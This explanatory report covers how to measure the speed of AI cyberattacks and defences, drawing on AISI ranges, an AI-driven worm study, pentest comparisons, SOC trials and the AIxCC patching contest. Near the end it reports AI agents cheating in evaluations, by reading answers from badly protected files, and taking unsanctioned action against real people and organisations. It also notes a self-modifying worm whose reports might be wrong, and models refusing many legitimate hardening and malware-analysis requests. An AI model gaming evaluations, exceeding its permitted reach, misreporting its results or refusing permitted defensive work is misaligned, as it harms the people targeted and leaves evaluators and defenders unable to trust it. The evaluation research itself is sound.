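AISI measures the length of task, in expert time, at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the others. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications, and each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time under these conditions at tasks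 that take an expert 16 minutes.

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The shorter doubling time multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year, rather than 2.8. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out.

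Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It also couldn't measure their horizons well, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Calculating a horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and without the token cap the models failed too rarely for AISI to calculate one.

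Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked the jump with about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The jump is therefore less likely to be a quirk of AISI's tasks, although Epoch's benchmarks mostly test exploit writing. AISI later reported results from 70 of its tasks, giving success rates over five attempts per task, but didn't update the doubling time.

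Peters' 2025 study found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. He used AI to help estimate most of the human completion times, and gave each model one attempt at each task. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than the larger o3, probably by chance. Peters later proposed improving the study with three to five attempts per task and time estimates from a paid security expert.

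That work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, so its results aren't fully independent of his. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

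| Study | Human times | Success rate | Limit per task | Horizon | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Measured for over a third of tasks, estimated for the rest | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months, before the two later models |
| Peters, 2025 | Mostly estimates, plus the fastest teams' times from past contests | 50% | 15 or 25 uses of tools on contest tasks | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
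| Lyptus Research, 2026 | From a study with ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |
| Petrov and Volkov, 2025 | Median contestant | 50% | Each team's choice | About 1 hour | Not estimated |

The six-minute and one-hour horizons describe models from roughly the same period. They may differ partly because they are based on different people's times. If the fastest team solves a challenge in six minutes and the median contestant takes an hour, the same AI success can count towards either horizon. Petrov and Volkov also timed contestants from when they first opened the files, so the times may include breaks or work on other challenges. But their estimate stayed at a similar order of magnitude when they counted only the better human teams as experts. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and the agents. Peters let his agents use their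 tools only a few times, while contest teams could tune their agents as they liked.

Doubling times agree better than horizons do, partly because some errors cancel. If every human time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task don't cancel, and the longest tasks have the fewest measured human times.

None of these doubling times can be converted into a speedup. A model whose horizon grows from one hour to two can do harder tasks, but may take longer on each of them. To measure speed, an evaluator could time every AI run, including the failures, on tasks for which people have already been timed. AISI's measured tasks would be a good place to start, since the human times, which are the more expensive ones to collect, already exist.

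## Timing a complete attack on a test network

An evaluator can time a complete attack without harming anyone by building a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. A range joins tasks into one operation by making later tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, an attacker may need a password from one machine to log on to the next, where they may find a program they have to reverse engineer. The evaluator can then measure directly how long the whole attack takes.

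### What to log

The end-to-end time shows whether AI made the operation faster, but not why. For that, the evaluator needs a log of the whole run.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Start and finish of each stage | Finding which stages got shorter and which ones overlapped |
| Idle time and its cause | Separating waits for a scan, for the model and for a person |
| Failed branches (lines of attack that the attacker gave up) | Counting the time that mistakes cost |
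| Human interventions | Telling AI working alone from AI with help |
| Alerts | Estimating when a defender could have noticed the attack |
| Tokens, number of agents and cost | Checking whether a faster run simply used more computing |

Evaluators should record when each failed branch starts and finishes. Suppose an AI system reaches its goal after ten hours, three of which it spent on a web server that didn't help it get there. The mistake made the operation three hours longer if the system did nothing else during that time, but it may have added nothing if other agents were making progress elsewhere.

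Stages rarely have clear boundaries, because an attacker often returns to reconnaissance after entering a new part of the network, so it is safer to log every command with its time and assign the stages afterwards. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### AISI's two ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four subnets. The AI agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so evaluators can also score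 incomplete attempts.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is little evidence of how well it handles industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

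Other models soon finished The Last Ones too. The most recent figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Reported | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
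|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

These completion rates don't show whether AI is faster than a person. The April and May posts and the joint assessment measure progress in steps and tokens and give no clock times. The 20-hour figure for a human expert is an estimate.

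With a budget of 100 million tokens per run, the agent could still be much faster or much slower than the expert. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need almost 12 days to write that many. But a total budget normally includes the text a model reads, often the same text many times. If the agent wrote only 1% of the tokens, the writing would take less than three hours, plus the time for reading and running tools.

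Costs are easier to find than times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far through the attack.

An evaluator who had clock times would still need the completion rates. Suppose a successful run takes five hours and a failed one takes eight. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 independent runs fails an average of 2.3 times before each success, so it needs an average of 23.7 hours to reach the goal, longer than the expert's 20. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 needs an average of 10.3 hours. Both figures assume that the attacker starts over after each failure.

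Ten runs is also a very small sample. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally capable, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

The average number of steps completed can't replace a measurement of time, because some steps take much longer than others. A model that reaches step 16 hasn't necessarily done half the work. AISI also points out that when a model stalls, evaluators can't tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the skill for that step or had trouble sustaining a long operation. An evaluator could test this by starting a fresh agent at the step where the first one stalled. If the fresh agent gets past it, the length of the run was probably the problem.

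*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI attacker completed a commercial training lab, capturing all five flags, in 77 minutes. To calculate a speedup, an evaluator would have to time comparable people in the same lab. Agents looked up published solutions during the paper's experiments, so the evaluator would first have to check whether the agent did so in this run.

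### A worm that ran for a week

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI attack spread through a larger network in a fixed time. Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions built a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of exploits, but this one used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor to work out a separate attack for each machine. The team released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time without human help.

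On average, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. Guan and colleagues report these as 73.8% and 61.8% of the network. The second percentage is correct, but the first should be 70%. The 73.8% appears to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified. Business Standard reported that the agent took over "nearly 70 per cent" of the machines in about a week, which is closer to the data than the paper's figure.

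The week was the length of the experiment, not the time the worm needed to reach a goal. An evaluator could measure end-to-end time by choosing a goal in advance, such as control of half the machines or of one particular server, and recording when each run reached it. The team's logs could provide these times because they record when the worm detected each flaw, exploited it and launched a new copy. But the main results can't show a speedup because they include no times for people attacking the same network.

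The measured times may also be shorter than a real worm would need, because the copies in the test shared a pool of graphics processors. A real worm might start with one processor and have to install its model on each suitable machine it captured. In a separate test, this installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

Even with the shared pool, the worm spread at a steady pace at first, then slowed when the harder machines were left. If every copy had added its full effort, the early spread should have sped up. Doubling the number of copies evidently doesn't double the speed of the attack. The copies may have competed for the processors or wasted time attacking the same machines.

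The success rates for each stage show where the worm lost time. It identified the flaw in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. In about two thirds of the failed exploits, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable technique, but the code was faulty. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time. Other copies kept retrying the difficult machines, so many failed attempts don't appear in the final count.

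Those failures could have exposed the worm on a monitored network. On the test network, every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or endpoint detection, which watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour. The worm also did nothing to conceal its activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as stronger evidence that AI can adapt an attack than that it can carry one out covertly.

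Other evaluators could copy how the team checked its logs. The worm could change its own program, which might have made its reports wrong, so the researchers also probed each machine directly. They counted a success only when the probe and the worm's report agreed.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran several AI agents on a university's real computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was their own system, ARTEMIS, which can send out helper agents to follow several leads at once. For a human baseline, they paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in the same network.

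The professionals agreed to spend at least ten hours on the work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They scored each flaw for technical difficulty and severity. The better of two ARTEMIS versions found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, who found between three and 13 each. The other version came seventh and cost $18.21 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. The models came out in 2025, so these rankings are probably out of date.

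This study measured how many flaws people and agents found in a fixed time and how serious the flaws were, but not how long an attack takes. No participant had to combine the flaws into one operation with a goal. ARTEMIS usually went longer between submissions than the professionals.

All ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave them control of a system, so an evaluator could still use the recordings to compare how long each person and each agent took to find the first. The evaluator would have to add some time to the highest-scoring professional's result, because that person had studied the network from outside before receiving the machine used for the test.

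The study also shows why the log should record the cause of idle time. Lin and colleagues counted people as active if they typed something within a three-minute window, and this active time did not correlate with success. Some participants started a scan and returned later for the results. If they had nothing else to do in the meantime, the scan was on the critical path even though nobody was typing.

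### Substituting AI one stage at a time

None of these studies shows how much speeding up one task shortens a whole attack. An evaluator could find out with a substitution experiment, running the same operation with people only, then with AI in one stage at a time, and finally with AI throughout.

In an invented example, an operation takes people 20 hours without AI. They spend four hours on reconnaissance, six on getting into the first server, seven on moving through the network, one on copying the data and two waiting for approval. In separate task tests, AI cuts reconnaissance to one hour and the next two stages to two hours each. It doesn't affect the copying or the approval. Adding up the stage times, as in Amdahl's law, gives a predicted total of eight hours with AI.

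| Who does the work | Predicted from task tests | Measured on the range |
|---|---|---|
| People only | – | 20 hours |
| AI does reconnaissance | 17 hours | 18 hours |
| AI gets into the first server | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| AI moves through the network | 15 hours | 16 hours |
| AI throughout | 8 hours | 7 hours |

When AI does the reconnaissance, the operation takes an hour longer than predicted. The log might show that the AI finished in one hour, as expected, but that people then spent an extra hour following false leads from its list of targets. The task test did not include that extra hour because timing stopped when the list was ready.

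An operation can also take longer than predicted because people have to read and reformat the AI's results, or because the AI does worse late in a long run than in a short test. Sometimes AI shortens a stage that used to overlap with a wait, and the rest of the wait now delays the operation, as with the servers that weren't ready in the earlier example. The log should distinguish these causes, since each adds time in a different part of the operation.

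With AI used in every stage, the operation takes an hour less than predicted. The AI might have started on the first server before finishing reconnaissance, or found a password that let it skip part of a stage. Good work in one stage can also make the next one easier, as when a detailed map of the network saves the attacker from trying the wrong machines. Or the task tests may have been harder than the same stages on the range.

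The single-stage runs saved two, four and four hours, so if the stages didn't affect each other, using AI throughout should have taken ten hours. It took seven. The extra three hours saved could have come from eliminating the hand-offs between people and AI that each single-stage run included. An evaluator who tested only one stage at a time would have underestimated how much time the full system saves.

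The people in the test need the tools they would normally have, including automated attack software that doesn't use AI. *Incalmo* (2025) included one such program, MITRE's Caldera, when it tested AI systems on ten simulated networks. Neither Caldera nor the AI systems that existed then could complete most of the attacks, but leaving Caldera out could have made gains that ordinary automation also provides look like gains from AI.

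As with single tasks, the evaluator can't fairly time the same person on the same attack twice, so they need several versions of the network with different names, addresses and flaws. AI runs are easy to repeat, so they can help check that the versions are about equally hard, though a version that is hard for AI may be easy for people.

The larger problem is the number of runs needed. If durations typically vary by a quarter of their average and eight teams work under each condition, the average for people only would be uncertain by about three and a half hours in either direction, and even the four hours saved on the first server could be luck. Measuring a 16-hour operation precisely enough to detect a one-hour gap would take about 64 runs. With one person per team at $60 an hour, that would cost roughly $60,000 for a single condition. Comparing only the stages that AI could have affected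 requires fewer runs, because variation in the other stages no longer affects the result.

Neither AISI nor the Toronto and Stanford teams ran this experiment. Lin and colleagues came closest when they gave one version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed. It had up to two hours at each of five hint levels, which ranged from detailed guidance to the machine's name alone, and it found every flaw at one or more levels. They conclude that its bottleneck was recognising flaws, not carrying out the attack. As in a substitution experiment, the hints supplied the results of part of the reconnaissance, but the published results show only whether ARTEMIS succeeded, not how much time the hints saved.

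### What ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alert. Each range also contains a deliberately placed route to the goal. The agent starts inside the network, so the measured time excludes gaining access and any earlier preparation.

These omissions probably make both people and AI look faster than they would be in a real attack, and they can also distort the speedup. If people need 20 hours on an unguarded range and AI needs five, the speedup is 4. If both must also spend a total of 40 hours waiting between actions to avoid detection, people take 60 hours and AI takes 45, so the speedup falls to 1.33. It would fall further if AI's actions were easier to detect and it had to wait longer.

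An easy improvement is to install detection software that records alerts but doesn't block anything. The evaluator can then work out when a defender could have stepped in. The alerts don't show how the attacker would have behaved under threat of discovery, so the evaluator still needs some runs in which an alert ends the attempt.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI defenders on the same network as their AI attacker. In one military scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was an AI defender. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times sooner on that network, but it failed to change passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

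Some of their other results are harder to interpret as speeds. On two simulated networks, the most effective defence reduced the flags captured from all to none, but those runs lasted only 60 minutes. An attacker slowed from 50 minutes to 70 would get the same zero as one stopped completely. All the authors work for the security company Alias Robotics or for the supplier of the military and company scenarios, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

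Defenders can also waste an attacker's time with decoys. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker using Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them. Two successes are too few to prove much, but the attacker aimed about 90% of its commands at the decoys, which suggests that decoys would slow even an attacker who eventually succeeded.

Decoys can also lead an evaluator to stop the clock too early. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of a web application. In the paper's tests, every successful exploit that the researchers confirmed was on the copy, and the real targets remained safe. The evaluator therefore has to check the real target before recording a finishing time, rather than rely on the attacker's claim of success.

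AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In late November 2026, the list of posts on its blog included no results from such a range.

AI can also be tested on real systems, where nobody has planted an attack route. AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model, using less than £150 of tokens, found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain. This is good evidence that AI can find a route nobody planted, but the token cost again doesn't measure how long the model took.

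A test on a live network may still face an unrealistic defence. In the ARTEMIS study, the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study also had no real approvals, so an evaluator would have to add an assumed wait for them.

Agents may also leave the planned route. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reads the answer from a badly protected file may finish in minutes, so evaluators should read the logs of unusually fast runs before accepting their times. While AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A range that gives agents a realistic internet connection therefore needs strict limits on what they can reach, and the log should record any delay those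 limits cause.

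## Timing the defence and comparing it with the attack

An attacker's speed matters only relative to the defender's. Defenders race attackers in two situations. When an intruder is inside a network, defenders have to shut them out before the attack reaches its goal. When a software flaw becomes known, defenders have to fix it on their machines before somebody exploits it. AI might help a lot in one situation and hardly at all in the other, so each should be timed separately.

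### The defender's clocks

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The intruder first gains access | An alert about the intrusion appears |
| Time to investigate | The alert appears | Someone reaches a correct verdict and names the affected machines |
| Time to contain | The intruder first gains access | The intrusion can no longer spread |
| Time to write a patch | The people who maintain the software learn of the flaw | A patch exists that removes the flaw and breaks nothing else |
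| Time to install a patch | The patch becomes available | The last machine in scope runs it |

Time to contain already includes detection and investigation, so adding the three times together would count some hours twice. The measurement also has to run until the intruder is shut out. After Capita quarantined the first infected device, the attackers stayed in the network for another six and a half days, so stopping the clock at the quarantine would have counted the attack as contained while they were still inside.

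An analyst's working time is a separate quantity. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. Its analysts, mostly students, review an alert, gather evidence, decide whether it is harmless or should go to someone more senior, and write up the result. If they pass the alert on, the investigation is still being timed after their own work ends. Writing up the result takes some of their time but doesn't necessarily delay the response.

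### Mistakes count against speed

A test of defensive speed has to add time for mistakes, because otherwise a defender could get the fastest time by closing every alert unread. For a wrongly closed alert, the natural amount to add is the time until somebody discovers the intrusion some other way.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents, or 2.9%, and raised false alarms in 85 of 319 harmless cases. Suppose a missed incident stays hidden for another 30 days. Even if the agent reached every verdict instantly, its average time to a correct verdict would be 21 hours, all of it from the 14 misses. An analyst who took two hours per incident but missed only 1% would average about nine hours, despite being slower than the agent on almost every incident.

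Real analysts may miss far more than 1%. *SIR-Bench* puts their usual rate at 10% to 15%, which would add 72 to 108 hours and make the agent faster than the analysts. But that range is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. A median would hide the problem, because the agent's median time would be close to zero whatever happened to the 14.

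Needless shutdowns are harder to convert into hours of delay. If an automated defender had disconnected a machine for two hours after each of the 85 false alarms, the organisation would have lost 170 machine-hours, but losing a payroll server for an hour in the last week of the month does more harm than losing a spare laptop for an hour. One solution is to set a limit on disruption, tune every defender to stay within it, and compare how fast they contain attacks. Time spent undoing mistakes also counts as disruption. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that an AI assistant cut investigations from three hours to one in a wargame on a cyber range, but analysts had to reverse some of the assistant's blocks, which were unintended.

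### What trials with analysts have found

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a product of his employer, Microsoft. The product is an agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 outside analysts classified 25 such emails as malicious or harmless, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group got the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it had classified as malicious came first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.

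The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, making it appear that the agent had cleared one of the five malicious emails and flagged one of the 20 harmless ones.

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. About 83% of that gain comes from not reading the emails that the agent had cleared. The analysts in the trial did read those emails, and Bono calculated the gain by subtracting the time they spent on them. The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of the emails in the queue are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent is as unreliable as the planted mistakes imply, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

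Over the whole queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but that would allow only about two seconds per email, too little to read it and its attachments. The agent evidently raised throughput much more than it sped up reading.

It could still shorten the wait before somebody looks at an attack. In a random queue of 25, a malicious email has twelve others ahead of it on average, so it waits about 27 minutes at the control group's pace. The four that the agent flagged correctly have only two ahead of them and wait less than six minutes. The fifth, which the agent wrongly cleared, waits about half an hour.

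Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also missed 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind. Bono concludes that showing people the cleared emails has little benefit, since they tend to agree with the agent. That is reasonable if the agent rarely errs, but at the planted error rate it would close a fifth of all malicious emails without anyone looking at them, and the clock on each would run until the attack was noticed some other way.

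*ContextBuddy* (2025) found that whether an AI assistant speeds people up can depend on how it gives guidance. People working alone took an average of 187 seconds per intrusion alert and classified 65.4% correctly. With one-time guidance from the assistant, they took 142 seconds and classified 86.5% correctly, a task speedup of 1.3. With iterative guidance, they took 183 seconds and were no more accurate than people working alone. The percentages imply about 13 people judging four alerts in each condition, so a larger study could well produce different results.

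Evidence from live operations covers more of the defender's work but is less certain about the cause. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono and two colleagues compared the change in incident resolution times at organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with the change at organisations that had not. Adoption was associated with a 30% reduction in mean resolution time, a speedup of 1.43. Bono and colleagues warn that they cannot draw a causal conclusion because the groups may differ in ways they could not observe. For example, a company that buys an AI assistant may be hiring analysts at the same time. Resolution times also fall when a team closes incidents too early, so such a study should count the ones that are reopened.

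AI can slow a defender down by refusing to help. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, cites an unreviewed benchmark of 2,390 tasks from a cyber defence competition, in which models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. The measured time for both defenders and attackers should include the time they spend rephrasing a request or setting up another model.

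### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known figure for the speed of AI patching is 45 minutes. It comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in real open-source programs and patching them without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A submission earned full points if it came immediately and half if it came at the last minute. The penalty for inaccuracy was small. A system that was right only half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its score for that challenge.

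According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and each completed task cost about $152.

It isn't clear whether the 45-minute average includes the time spent finding the vulnerability. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* calls it the average time to patch, while Kathleen Fisher of DARPA described it as the time "to find, to patch" a vulnerability. Finding a flaw in a large program can take much longer than fixing it, so these would be very different achievements. The average also leaves out the 20 planted flaws that no team patched. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that teams worked under strict time limits. A patch that needed longer than the limit counts as a failure and isn't included in the average.

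The 45 minutes also don't include a proper check of the patch. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers validated submissions by hand after the contest ended. In the two highest-scoring systems, 16% and 21% of the patches were wrong. In two other systems, more than two thirds were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose patching agents. Experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic test, and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions instead of removing its cause, and one removed a crash but got the colours at the edge of an image wrong. Reviewing each agent's 50-odd patches took a person-week, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. If writing and checking take 45 minutes each and a fifth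 of patches have to be rewritten and rechecked, a correct patch takes just under two hours on average.

The contest had no human baseline. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* puts the usual engineering effort at 6 to 40 hours of labour per flaw, but that labour was on other flaws in other programs, so dividing those hours by 45 minutes wouldn't give a task speedup.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems kept running. Three had severe stability problems. Two stalled, probably because one challenge, the network-analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. The third stopped working after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory. The winning system had a self-imposed limit of 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and with Wireshark its AI spent most of that time waiting for the program to compile. As a result, the system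 failed to patch at least one flaw that one of its agents could fix in a laboratory test.

### From a patch to a protected machine

A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the American health research agency that co-funded the contest, said that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in healthcare and 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes her as saying that small hospitals and similar organisations are "target rich, but cyber poor". Semiconductor Engineering gives a median patching time of 35 days for critical flaws in web applications, about 61 days for flaws on internet-facing machines, and an average of 252 days for all flaws. It also reports that attackers need about five days to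 start exploiting a flaw.

These figures mix medians with averages and urgent flaws with trivial ones, and a few forgotten machines can push an average into the hundreds of days. They are still good enough to show that installing a fix takes weeks or months, while writing one takes hours or days.

Suppose a patch takes 40 hours to write and 60 days to install. If AI cuts the writing to 45 minutes, the total falls from 1,480 hours to 1,441, a speedup of 1.03. Halving the installation time instead would give a speedup of 1.95.

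CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* reports a starker comparison by Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells AI security tools. Defenders get 15 days to patch a flaw once the US government lists it as known to be exploited, but an AI-based attack framework called HexStrike exploited thousands of Citrix network devices in less than ten minutes. The 15 days are a deadline, so they don't show how long defenders actually took, and the ten minutes cover only a burst of exploitation within a longer attack. A fair comparison would have to time both sides from when the flaw becomes public.

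Lohn gives several reasons why testing and installation usually hold the defence back, and AI would affect each of them differently. Some organisations have too few people to work through a long list of updates. A reliable AI system could do much of that work, even if it weren't brilliant. Other organisations can't tell whether an update will break something in their unusual mix of systems. Judging that takes expertise, and mistakes can be very disruptive. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Others know what to install but have promised customers to limit how often they restart the service. A more intelligent AI system wouldn't shorten that wait, but live patching, which updates a program while it runs, could. Updates may also need approval, which managers can speed up, with or without AI, by delegating the decision in advance.

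An evaluator who times installation should therefore log the reason for each day of waiting. A 60-day delay could come from understaffing, in which case AI might cut it to a week, or from having to wait for the next permitted restart.

Defenders can also delay the attacker. Lohn notes that one purpose of many layers of defence is to delay an attacker until somebody notices. A delay does little good if nobody investigates during it, so an evaluator can't judge how useful it is by timing the attacker alone.

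### A race with uncertain times

Suppose an attacker and a defender start at the same moment and each need 100 hours on average. Real durations vary, and the exponential distribution is the simplest way to represent this. Under it, a side that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next hour no matter how long it has been working.

If the attacker's mean time is a hours and the defender's is d, their chances of finishing in any short moment are in the ratio 1/a to 1/d. The attacker's share of the first finishes is therefore:

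P(attacker finishes first) = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/d) = d / (a + d)

If the attacker and the defender each take a mean of 100 hours, the attacker wins half the time. Suppose AI can cut the attacker's mean to 64 hours, as in the invented operation, and the defender's to 50.

| Who has AI | Attacker's mean | Defender's mean | Attacker finishes first | Expected successes from 10 attacks | Expected successes from 20 attacks |
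|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 hours | 100 hours | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Attacker only | 64 hours | 100 hours | 61% | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Defender only | 100 hours | 50 hours | 33% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Both | 64 hours | 50 hours | 44% | 4.4 | 8.8 |

When both sides have AI, the defender's chance of winning each contest rises. But if AI also lets the attackers launch 20 attacks a month instead of 10, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 8.8 a month. To bring that back to 5, the defender would have to cut its mean time to about 21 hours.

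This result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Exponentially distributed times vary a lot, so the slower side often wins by luck. If each side's times instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean, the attacker wins only 25% of the contests in which both have AI. Twenty attacks then produce 4.9 successes, slightly fewer than the original ten did, so the defender ends up slightly better off instead of much worse off, even with the same average times and the same doubling of attacks. Readers can't distinguish these cases when only a test's average times are published.

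The model also assumes that both sides start at the same time. In the invented operation, the attacker saved 36 hours on exploit development, which happens on the attacker's own machines before the defender has anything to detect. That saving doesn't affect a race that begins with the break-in, but it does matter in the race over a newly published flaw, where both sides can start on the day of publication.

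A late alert can undo the defender's gain. Suppose the defender's 50 hours start at the alert, which comes 24 hours after the break-in. The attacker has a 31% chance of finishing before the alert and, if it hasn't finished by then, a 44% chance of still beating the defender, which makes its overall chance 61%. Delaying the attacker helps the defender. If a rule holds the attacker up for 24 hours while the defender is already at work, the attacker's chance falls from 44% to 27%.

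Defenders also differ in speed. Suppose half of them need an average of 10 hours and half need 90, so the overall mean is still 50. An attacker who picks targets at random wins 36% of the time, but one who can recognise the slow defenders and attacks only them wins 58%.

Finally, the model treats each contest as separate, although the same people may have to handle all of them. If attacks double from ten to 20 a month while the defence time for each halves from 100 hours to 50, the total stays at 1,000 hours a month. If those hours are all labour, the defenders are as busy as before, and another ten attacks a month would create a backlog that pushes the mean above 50 hours. An attacker who loses a race may also return with the same exploit, so some of the defender's wins only delay the attack.

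### Deception and detection

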